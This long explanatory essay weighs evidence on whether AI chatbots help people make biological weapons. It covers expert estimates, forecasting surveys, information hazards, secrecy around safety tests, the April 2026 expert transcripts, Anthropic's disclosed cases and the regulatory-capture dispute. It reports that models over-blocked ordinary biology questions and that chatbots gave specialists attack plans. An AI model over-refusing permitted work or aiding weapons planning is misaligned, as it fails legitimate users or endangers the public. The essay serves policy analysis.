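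Montague's final figure follows from his assumptions, which together leave one person in 10,000. But Olvera also reports that Montague thought about 1,000 people in universities had the necessary access, before he considered whether they knew how to do the crucial step. His percentages for equipment and for working unnoticed leave only 400 to 700 people, including those in industry.

The two final estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, nearly all of it because Montague requires that a person could work unnoticed for hundreds of days. Without that requirement, he would get 4,000 to 7,000 people, almost the same as Sharkey's corrected range, because his larger starting group roughly cancels out his stricter assumptions about equipment and knowledge. Olvera says the experts disagreed about how difficult the crucial step is and about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory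 at night. Judging by these estimates, the second disagreement, which is about supervision rather than biology, matters far more.

Montague's figure is probably too low for another reason. He multiplies his percentages as if they were unrelated, but people who know a technique tend to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, his total would be ten times as high, at 400 to 700. Both experts counted people who could do this with their existing skills, so neither figure is an estimate of what AI adds.

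A low estimate of how many people can do this work is also less reassuring about the future than it looks, because any newcomers would increase the total by a larger proportion. If AI enabled another 1,000 Americans to do it, Sharkey's corrected total would rise by 13% to 20%, while Montague's would become about 15 to 26 times as large. Montague could fairly reply that a chatbot can't give anyone an unwatched laboratory, which, on his assumptions, is what most people lack.

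### What experts forecast

To measure opinion more systematically, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answers would change if AI models acquired particular abilities.

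According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a probability of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and o3 had matched the team by April 2025.

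Some months after o3's result, Parry and colleagues asked different people a slightly broader question, and the median was again 0.3%. This suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5% a year. Perhaps the people in the later survey hadn't heard about o3, or were less worried to begin with. People may also overestimate how much a test result would change their minds until they see one.

Other survey answers also give reason not to take the fivefold increase too literally. The experts in the first survey gave a median risk of 1.25% for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. That was slightly lower than their median for a high test score, even though the virus scenario would be far more alarming. In Parry and colleagues' survey, respondents' median risk estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a future laboratory trial in which participants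 with LLMs succeeded five times as often as those without. Medians from small groups are noisy, and these scenarios are hard to think about, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact numbers.

The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A speaker who says that "experts" put the risk at 0.3% is not misquoting anyone, but is leaving out most of what the survey found. Retellings have made the result even less precise. A *TIME* article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted called the epidemic a "pandemic" and attributed the median to the "average" respondent.

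The experts were more hopeful about prevention. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make a live virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards in place. The lower figure assumes that developers keep their models' weights private and make their models' safeguards hard to get round, and that the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

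### Where specialists stood in autumn 2026

By October 2026 Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, the lead author of the sceptical 2024 article in the *Bulletin*, was also warning about AI. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had just said that AI could make it easier for terrorists to obtain biological weapons. Lentzos told the *Guardian* that she was most concerned about organisations and states that already have skilled scientists and good laboratories, according to Enikos' *MI5*. She thought AI makes existing expertise more powerful but does not remove the need for it.

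She hadn't really changed sides. She still said that information was only part of the problem, and that practical experience, materials and large-scale production remained serious obstacles. Her new concern follows naturally from the argument from tacit knowledge. If models are good at facts and ideas but can't teach manual skill, they will be most useful to people who already have the skill. Transformer reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, the companies' models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily.

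Pačesa was less worried even about skilled groups, because he thought AI wouldn't make much difference to people who already had the materials and facilities. Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist who saw little present danger in chatbots, was less sure about models designed for biological research. Enikos reports that some of these models can already generate the genomes of viable viruses that have never existed in nature.

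The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, because models can help them search the literature, solve problems and make up for some of the expertise that used to take decades to gain. Its analysts and Lentzos disagree more about who can use that help than about what the models can do.

Public warnings are more vivid when they describe an amateur with a chatbot, but many specialists find that scenario the least convincing. They would object less to a warning about skilled teams and states, though such a warning is harder to illustrate and has less to do with products that most people use.

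Specialists also disagreed about what to do. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, told the *Guardian* that no country yet had a formal policy to protect people against this kind of misuse. He wanted mandatory independent testing of new models before release, and restrictions on the most dangerous biological data. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned against making regulation of a new technology the first response. She preferred export controls and inspections, which disrupt secret weapons programmes whether or not they use AI. She also wanted researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI tools before anyone writes rules for those tools.

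## Why can so little of the evidence be published?

Specialists who disagree about how hard a weapon is to make often can't see the same evidence. Amodei gave senators only a coarse summary of Anthropic's tests, and the researchers who ran the open-weight hackathon kept their checklist private. People who withhold such details usually say that publishing them could help an attacker.

### Harm from true information

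Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this worry its usual name. An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A recipe that a chatbot made up is therefore not an information hazard, however alarming it looks. Someone who withholds a chatbot's answer for safety's sake implies that at least part of it is right.

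Publishing the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen can be hazardous, but so can publishing a general idea or drawing attention to something already public.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) apply the concept to biology and argue that nobody can divide the subject neatly into safe and secret parts, because much of it has both good and bad uses and new findings often build on public ones. They suggest asking how many other pieces of information an attacker would still lack, and how much a given piece adds to what the attacker could already find, because the hardest pieces to discover are the most dangerous to publish.

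The danger also depends on who might be reading. Lewis and colleagues think an easily discovered fact can be shared widely if the worry is a few highly capable attackers, who would probably find it themselves. If the worry is a large number of unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy fact is risky, because many of them would never have found it. Someone warning about AI therefore has a fairly good reason to keep a chatbot's answers secret if they fear amateurs, but a weaker one if they fear states, at least for answers that a state's own scientists could easily work out.

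Even a warning without details can backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme. But so many newspapers have now described the general idea of an AI-assisted bioweapon that one more vague warning probably adds little risk.

### What a warning has to leave out

A vague warning is safe to print but gives readers nothing to check, while one detailed enough to convince a virologist might also help an attacker. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, faced this problem after an AI company hired him to test a chatbot. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the article for which Esvelt gave Dance his transcripts, begins with Relman's experience. The chatbot had planned an attack for him and answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. He asked the newspaper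 to withhold the name of the pathogen and other specifics, and he couldn't name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Readers learn that the chatbot shook him so badly that he went for a walk, but they can't tell whether the plan would have worked or how much of it he could have found with a search engine.

Still, much of the information needed to check a warning would not help anyone build a weapon. This includes the number of times researchers asked a question, the share of answers that were right, and the score of a control group.

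Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist whose firm Gryphon Scientific tested models for Anthropic in 2023, published some of this harmless detail in a statement to a Senate forum that December (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). He explains that his staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack and asked each one at least ten times. The models answered almost all of them accurately "at least sometimes", and some critical ones nearly always.

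He gave no percentages. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. It would answer most questions accurately "at least sometimes", even though a novice who asked once would usually get a wrong answer. A model that was right nine times in ten would fit the same description. Percentages would have shown senators which kind of model he had tested without revealing any biology to an attacker.

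### Does secrecy protect weak claims?

Critics can't easily refute a result they can't see, so they suspect that secrecy protects weak claims. Secrecy can do this even when everyone acts in good faith. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that the existing antitoxins did not neutralise. To keep the toxin from attackers, they got permission to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database. Other laboratories later received samples of the bacteria that made the toxin, and their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues add that the secrecy had severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

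A few competent laboratories with samples were enough to correct the mistake. Nobody had to give the sequence to the whole world first.

Something similar may have happened with AI. Casagrande told the Senate forum about an exercise by RAND and his own firm, in which teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet. There was no significant difference on the scientific side, and he called the finding preliminary. RAND's report the following year, apparently on the same exercise, found no significant difference in combined scores. An operational advantage may not show up in a combined score, so both accounts may be true. But they leave different impressions, and outsiders can compare them only because RAND published its results.

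Secrecy is not in itself a sign that evidence is weak. Defenders of secrecy can point out that nuclear security also relies on restricted evidence, since governments keep weapon designs secret and nobody doubts that the weapons exist. But the public has plenty of other evidence that nuclear weapons work, including two destroyed cities and decades of test explosions. Nuclear secrecy therefore hides the details of a danger that everyone accepts, whereas the hidden material about AI and biology is often the main evidence that the danger exists.

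The American case for invading Iraq may be a closer comparison. In 2003 the United States, relying on secret intelligence, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Investigators found none after the invasion.

### When to believe what you can't see

The botulinum claim was overturned because independent people had access to the bacteria and could publish their disagreement. Relman had access but was less free to speak. He could tell The New York Times that he thought the company's new safeguards were insufficient, but he could not name the company.

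Knowing the method also helps, even if the material stays secret. A reader who knows that graders worked blind and that a control group had internet access can rule out some common mistakes without seeing the answers.

A record of publishing null results also matters. Suppose an organisation runs 20 independent tests of a model that gives no help, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. If the organisation announces only alarming results, its announcements are very weak evidence that the model helps. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site have all published null results, so this worry applies less to them.

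Anthropic has also published reassuring findings. In September 2026 it wrote that its tests of 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, clearly showed they were well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. This is compatible with its 2025 precautions for Opus 4, which concerned people with only a basic science background.

### Ways round the dilemma

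Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing something harmless. Active Site's participants worked with a virus that could not copy itself, so the researchers could publish every success rate. Outsiders can check the statistics, but they still have to judge how well harmless tasks represent dangerous ones.

Another approach is to have a board read the dangerous material on everyone else's behalf. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reported that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, read their papers and recommended against publishing them. Both papers came out in 2012, after a moratorium on such research and many meetings between governments.

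Outsiders could learn from the board's advice that qualified people had read the papers and thought them dangerous. They could learn less about whether the findings were right, which the board was not mainly there to decide. The advice also came late, after Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument about whether to release something also draws attention to it, and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most.

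Outside testing suits AI better, because testers can examine both what a model does and whether its answers are dangerous. Gryphon's work for Anthropic was an early example. In one test, the firm asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that simulated what was available several months or a year earlier. These simulated older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study in 2022 would probably have found little risk, while one in 2024 might find models that could truly aid misuse. This was still a forecast, but unlike most warnings of 2023, it was based on a measured trend.

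He also admitted that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much LLMs would help an attacker. His statement gives outsiders an expert's opinion, a fair idea of how he reached it and a frank account of what was missing. But Anthropic had approached the firm, and a tester who hopes for more work has some reason to please the client. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents. This would make outside testing more common, but testers would be independent only if developers couldn't pick the ones they liked.

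### Test tubes at the White House

Casagrande also gave officials a private demonstration of what chatbots could teach people. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how he carried a small black box into the White House grounds in the spring of 2023 to brief them. A chatbot had given him the recipe, and the box held the ingredients in a dozen test tubes. They could potentially cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly.

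Published accounts of the box differ on basic facts. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes a longer passage of the Bloomberg article, in which the chatbot is Anthropic's Claude, Esvelt buys the synthetic DNA and Casagrande assembles the box. In The New York Times account, Esvelt consults ChatGPT and packs the tubes himself, and a colleague takes the box to the meeting. Perhaps they used both chatbots and shared the work, but an outsider cannot find out.

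The officials could see that someone had bought the ingredients with a chatbot's advice, but not whether a search engine would have done as well or whether a novice could have done the laboratory work needed to make them dangerous. Chemjobber, who blogs about chemistry, complained that it was easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. This is unfair, because DNA made to order for a particular virus is much closer to that virus than a steak is. It is worrying that anyone could buy it so easily, but this is mostly evidence about the companies that sell DNA, and Esvelt could presumably have placed the order without a chatbot.

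Casagrande's written statement that December was much more careful, with caveats that a box of test tubes couldn't convey. He may well have given the officials the same caveats in person, but people who hear the story second-hand are more likely to remember the test tubes.

### The transcripts of April 2026

For its article of 29 April 2026, The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from experts, some of whom had tested models for AI companies. It described several in general terms and withheld the details that seemed most dangerous. It also showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, a check that the White House demonstration had not offered.

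Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, for whom making a virus is not necessarily the main difficulty. The article also quotes Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, who doubted that a do-it-yourself attacker could make a virus but worried about experienced attackers. These comments better support a warning about skilled people than one about amateurs.

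Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. One dispute was over a recipe Claude had given Esvelt for a toxin to sterilise rodents. He said a biologist could adapt it to people relatively easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text was very different from what someone would need to act. A toxicologist with the transcript could probably tell who was right, but publishing it would be safe only if Sanderford was right. Google likewise said that Esvelt's chats with an earlier Gemini model contained only public, harmless information. If so, printing them in full would prove the company's point and do no damage.

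Independent reviewers could not correct for how the experts had chosen the transcripts. The experts shared the conversations that alarmed them, and readers don't learn how many other conversations were useless or how the answers compared with a web search. The transcripts are good evidence that chatbots sometimes give answers that worry specialists, but not of how often this happens or of uplift.

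The scientists knew that publicity might help attackers, but hoped it would push companies to make their products safer. One anonymous scientist had asked a Google tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer that he thought was partly wrong but could still be a significant help. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer that question, so the publicity may have done some good.

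A criminal trial might produce better evidence than chats with experts. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing a toxin attack for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. If the case comes to trial, the defence may be able to examine and dispute the chatbots' answers. Relying on public reports, OpenAI replied that he had asked for information already available online.

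### Anthropic's five cases

The five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved real users with their own projects, not experts trying to provoke a bad answer.

| Project | What Claude did | Why Anthropic was concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant application on a mosquito-borne virus | Anthropic's filter blocked the first requests; Claude later helped edit the project's documents | The research could make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was to host it |
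| Research on bird flu | Older, weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data | The work could produce a strain with pandemic potential |
| Grant application on poxviruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour | The findings could help someone strengthen a virus as well as weaken one |
| Catalogue of animal venoms, for new painkillers and other drugs | Claude helped build the catalogue and a design tool | The tool could also design paralysing compounds |
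| Redesign of toxins, largely for medical uses | Claude helped with the research and with progress reports | The user told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague |

Anthropic's report does not support the title of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, because the company did not assert that the scientists intended harm. Headlines that called the efforts "blocked" were also only partly right. Anthropic's filters stopped the original requests in the first case and kept the bird flu researcher away from stronger models. In the other three cases, Claude did much of what the users wanted, and Anthropic banned their accounts afterwards. The company had built its filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on other things.

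Anthropic withheld the scientists' identities and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques, though it did name several of the viruses. Publishing the techniques would be an information hazard. The company said it hid the scientists' identities because exposure could harm people who might have done nothing wrong. Both reasons are good, but the omissions left outside virologists and journalists with almost nothing they could use to check the account.

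Legitimate research was hard to tell from weapons work because the two can look identical in a chat log. Someone who studies how a poxvirus resists the immune system may want to weaken the virus or strengthen it, and needs much of the same knowledge either way. Leong reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said users rarely ask for a bioweapon outright. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

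Anthropic therefore relied on circumstantial evidence, some of it weaker than it seems. Wain-Hobson asked why people doing basic research would hide who they were. One possible reason is that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so even a cancer researcher there would have to hide. Military involvement is also inconclusive, because military institutes work on vaccines too. The user's instruction to keep the toxins vague is harder to explain innocently, because it applied to progress reports, which were not meant for Anthropic. But scientists sometimes hide unpublished work from rivals, so this isn't proof of a weapons programme either.

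The company also argues that open malice often signals an unsophisticated user, because sophisticated users hide their aims. The Soviet example shows that this can be true. But it is a dangerous way to judge particular cases, because an innocent project and a well-hidden weapons project would both show no malice. Telling them apart requires other evidence, most of which Anthropic kept private.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It took the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers wanted its models for work with possible military uses, but said they were not evidence of an imminent threat that Claude had made worse. The cases support this modest conclusion if Anthropic described them accurately.

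Outsiders can't tell whether it did. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things that "cannot be verified". The company could let a few virologists read the logs in confidence and publish their opinions, including any disagreement. This would answer the complaint without publicly naming anyone. The New York Times did roughly this with its transcripts in April.

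Anthropic shared findings from the first case with governments and other AI companies, so some people outside the company may be able to check that one. Fewer US officials may have the expertise to do so than before. The White House biosecurity team had as many as 30 people at the end of Biden's term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but staff cuts early in Trump's second term depleted it. By August 2026 the White House was again trying to strengthen its defences against biological attack.

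## Was the biological risk inflated to justify AI laws?

People who can't check a warning often look at who is giving it and what that person might gain. Since 2023, critics have accused AI companies and the philanthropists close to them of exaggerating catastrophic risks, including bioweapons, to win laws that would protect the largest companies from competition. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it for its own benefit.

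The strongest version of the charge is roughly that a few rich donors with money in AI companies pay for research on AI and bioweapons, and for staff who advise legislators. On this account, the research is weak, but legislators hear about it from so many apparently independent experts that they stop asking whether the danger is real. They then write rules that only wealthy companies can afford to follow, or that discourage developers from releasing a model for free, which leaves the companies that warned about their own products with fewer competitors.

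The full charge consists of four claims: that the speakers overstated the evidence, that they stood to gain, that they knew they were overstating it, and that the laws depended on the overstatement. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Who made the charge, and about what

Brendan Bordelon of Politico did the most to document the funding. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, placed the fellows through the non-profit Horizon Institute. The three senators leading AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $5.5 million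 to study AI risk and, a month later, $10 million to study biosecurity.

Bordelon also found close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Most of the critics in that article were talking about AI in general. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was talking about machines taking over the world when he called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction". Bordelon's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, is much more about biology. One biosecurity researcher in Washington called the donors' influence "an epic infiltration". Another complained that policymakers had skipped research into whether there is a risk at all. Both stayed anonymous to avoid trouble with funders, so their claims are as hard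 for readers to check as a company's secret tests.

Two critics gave their names. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the supposedly dangerous information in a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers was "stuff that you can literally Google". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pushed staff towards catastrophic biological risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that it had worked on large-scale threats long before its first grant in 2016, and that it had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. Connell's complaint was therefore mostly about how people study pandemics, and only indirectly about AI.

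Defenders of open-weight models have made the charge about biology too. Besides 1a3orn's audit of the 2023 papers, a typical example is a comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 essay about models that could help amateurs make bioweapons. The commenter, who came from another technical field, called much of AI safety research "self-serving nonsense" and found it suspicious that the leading AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings, all seemed to agree that open models would lead to mass death.

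David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The passages of the essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* compare AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and don't mention disease. Sacks's post is evidence that he distrusted Anthropic's warnings, but he didn't say that the biological ones were false.

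### What the laws say about biology

Sacks's "frenzy" included two California bills on powerful AI models, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Legislators passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024 by large majorities, including 48 to 15 in the Assembly. It would have required companies that spend $100 million training a model, or $10 million modifying one, to test whether it could enable critical harm (CalMatters, 2024). Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so that September. A year later he signed its milder successor, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

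Biology is prominent in both bills. The findings in *SB 1047* list biological weapons first among the weapons of mass destruction that AI might help create. But the bill's definition of critical harm was much broader. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits without supervision, and other harms of similar severity.

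Other lawmakers drew up similar lists.

| Measure | Dangers it covers | Provisions about biology alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | CBRN weapons in the hands of non-experts; powerful cyberattacks; models that evade human control | A lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences; screening of synthetic DNA |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; unsupervised crimes by a model; comparable harms | None |
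| SB 53, California, 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; models that evade control | None |
| RAISE Act, New York, as legislators first passed it in 2025 | CBRN weapons; crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None |

Each of these measures would still have a purpose without the concern about bioweapons. President Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American laws apply only to the largest developers. New York's legislators later brought the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to SB 53. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

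A bill may list four dangers and pass because people are afraid of one, so the legal text can't show how much biology mattered politically. In 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to senators about existential risks from AI, particularly in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". When Wiener promoted SB 53, a press release on the California State Senate's website quoted a state working group as saying that evidence had grown for both CBRN risks from novices and loss of control. Biology was therefore one of the two dangers that Wiener's supporters emphasised, and SB 53 might have been harder to pass without it.

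The drafters also anticipated the complaint that the information is already online. An early version of SB 1047, which a California State Senate committee analysed, counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is close to a legal definition of uplift. SB 53 similarly excludes information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis.

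If Raji was right that chatbots only repeat what a search engine finds, most of their answers about biology would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information already publicly available in a "substantially similar" form. Companies would still have to publish their plans, but the biological part would have little to cover. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers fifty scattered facts into one clear explanation, because a court would have to decide whether the scattered facts were already "substantially similar" to it.

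### Did the speakers overstate the evidence?

Some people did inflate the risk, particularly in 2023, as 1a3orn's audit showed. The working group whose wording Wiener used in 2025 had a better basis for its claims because models were improving quickly on written tests, but it relied partly on AI companies' own reports. It also referred specifically to novices, and the laboratory trial that Active Site published in 2026 gave little support to its claim about them.

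Some of the critics' claims have also held up poorly. Raji's remark was a reasonable objection to the studies of 2023, but the later written trials have weakened it. Two biosecurity researchers told Bordelon that they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. This was a fair comment on the models of the time, but a lack of evidence is not very reassuring about models that nobody has built yet.

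Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, similarly told Bordelon that data on catastrophes is limited because they haven't happened. He is right that the limited data doesn't make the worry unfounded, but it doesn't support the worry either.

### Who stood to gain?

The financial ties are real, and Bordelon may have understated them in one respect. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, stressed the organization's separation from Horizon and wouldn't say how much it had spent on fellows since its initial grant of nearly $3 million. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times that grant. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy,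 so if he keeps the promise, Anthropic's success would fund his causes rather than enrich him.

Levine argued that rules on powerful models would not help the leading companies, because the costs fall on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and not on start-ups whose models are less dangerous. Critics replied that rich companies can absorb the costs and smaller ones can't. Both arguments are partly right. Suppose a law applies only to training runs that cost at least $100 million, and complying costs $5 million whatever the company's size. A start-up with cheaper runs pays nothing, but compliance adds 5% to the cost of a challenger's $100 million run and only 0.5% to a market leader's $1 billion run.

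Open-weight developers had a better complaint about SB 1047. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that if someone spent less than $10 million modifying a large model, the original developer would have been responsible for the result. A company that has published its model's parameters can't monitor how people use the model or cut them off, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. The bill would therefore have been harder on open-weight models, whether or not anyone intended this.

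Most of the leading companies didn't want the laws that were said to favor them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53. Sacks's accusation therefore fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole, but Anthropic didn't support every rule that might have helped it. In 2023 Clark opposed licensing AI developers because it looked like "picking winners", while Sam Altman was urging Congress to adopt it.

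Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a rebuttal stressing how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). SB 53 partly supports Anthropic's side, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and very few start-ups come near that.

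Companies have also taken precautions that made their products less useful. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update cut these false alarms by about 85%, but not until August. Researchers are valuable customers, and a company that talked about bioweapons only as advertising would have little reason to annoy them. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, though strict filters also protect it from lawsuits and bad publicity.

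Funded research didn't always produce the expected result. RAND had already received its $10 million biosecurity grant when it published its 2024 study, whose null result didn't help anyone trying to alarm Congress. But Connell's complaint was about which subjects researchers choose, and RAND's honest reporting of one result doesn't answer it. A funder can make catastrophe the main subject of a field without influencing any study's findings, and legislators may then hear about little else.

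### Did they know they were exaggerating?

Almost nobody has offered public evidence that the biological risk was inflated to justify AI laws. Good evidence would be something like an internal message in which a company's staff called the risk negligible while its executives were warning Congress about it. Bordelon's closest evidence was an email from Alstott, who had shown about 40 congressional staff a proposal for licensing AI developers. Alstott asked the people he emailed to keep the document "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't finished. The email shows that Alstott was lobbying discreetly, but not that he doubted the danger.

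Even some critics of the advocates describe them as sincere. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the effective altruism movement and now criticises it, told Bordelon that its members "literally believe that they’re saving the world". Representative Ted Lieu wondered why tech-funded groups never lobbied him about biased facial recognition, but he said of people in the industry who warn of existential threats, "I believe that they believe what they're saying."

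People can exaggerate a risk sincerely. Someone whose employer, friends and funders all expect a catastrophe may accept a weak study that they would have rejected if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Such bias is a more plausible accusation than deliberate deceit. It fits how people cited the 2023 papers and doesn't require a conspiracy. Colleagues can correct it by checking sources, as 1a3orn did.

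The essay on open-weight models is an interesting test because its author takes the biological risk very seriously. The author estimates that releasing models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The estimate combines an added pandemic risk of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" with the roughly 30 million deaths from COVID-19. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3% or some much deadlier pandemics. The author admits that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on the number of even slightly competent bioterrorists.

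The author advises people who are mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open-weight models, which would be surprising if bioweapons were just a pretext for restricting those models. The author argues that open-weight models help outside researchers study AI safety, which could prevent more deaths than restrictions would, and that a fight with supporters of open models would be "politically costly". A suspicious reader could object that people who consider political consequences when choosing their campaigns might also do so when choosing their warnings. But the author published the whole calculation, including the deaths, which makes deception seem less likely.

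### The opponents' interests

The people who make the charge have financial interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups tend to do better when start-ups face fewer rules. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models when it opposed SB 1047. Google and OpenAI would have had to pay for testing. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit most of the organised opposition to these laws.

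Raji and Venkatasubramanian had no obvious financial stake, but they wanted Congress to deal with other problems, such as bias and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought legislators would give technology only "one shot" before losing interest, so time spent on bioweapons would leave less for those problems. This gave both of them a motive, though not a dishonest one, to doubt the biological risk.

Bordelon's anonymous biosecurity researchers depended on the funders they were criticising. They had a financial interest in keeping quiet, so their criticism is a little more credible than the same words from an investor. But all of these interests are mainly a reason to check a person's claims before repeating them, and none of them shows who is right about biology.

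### Rules for DNA instead of models

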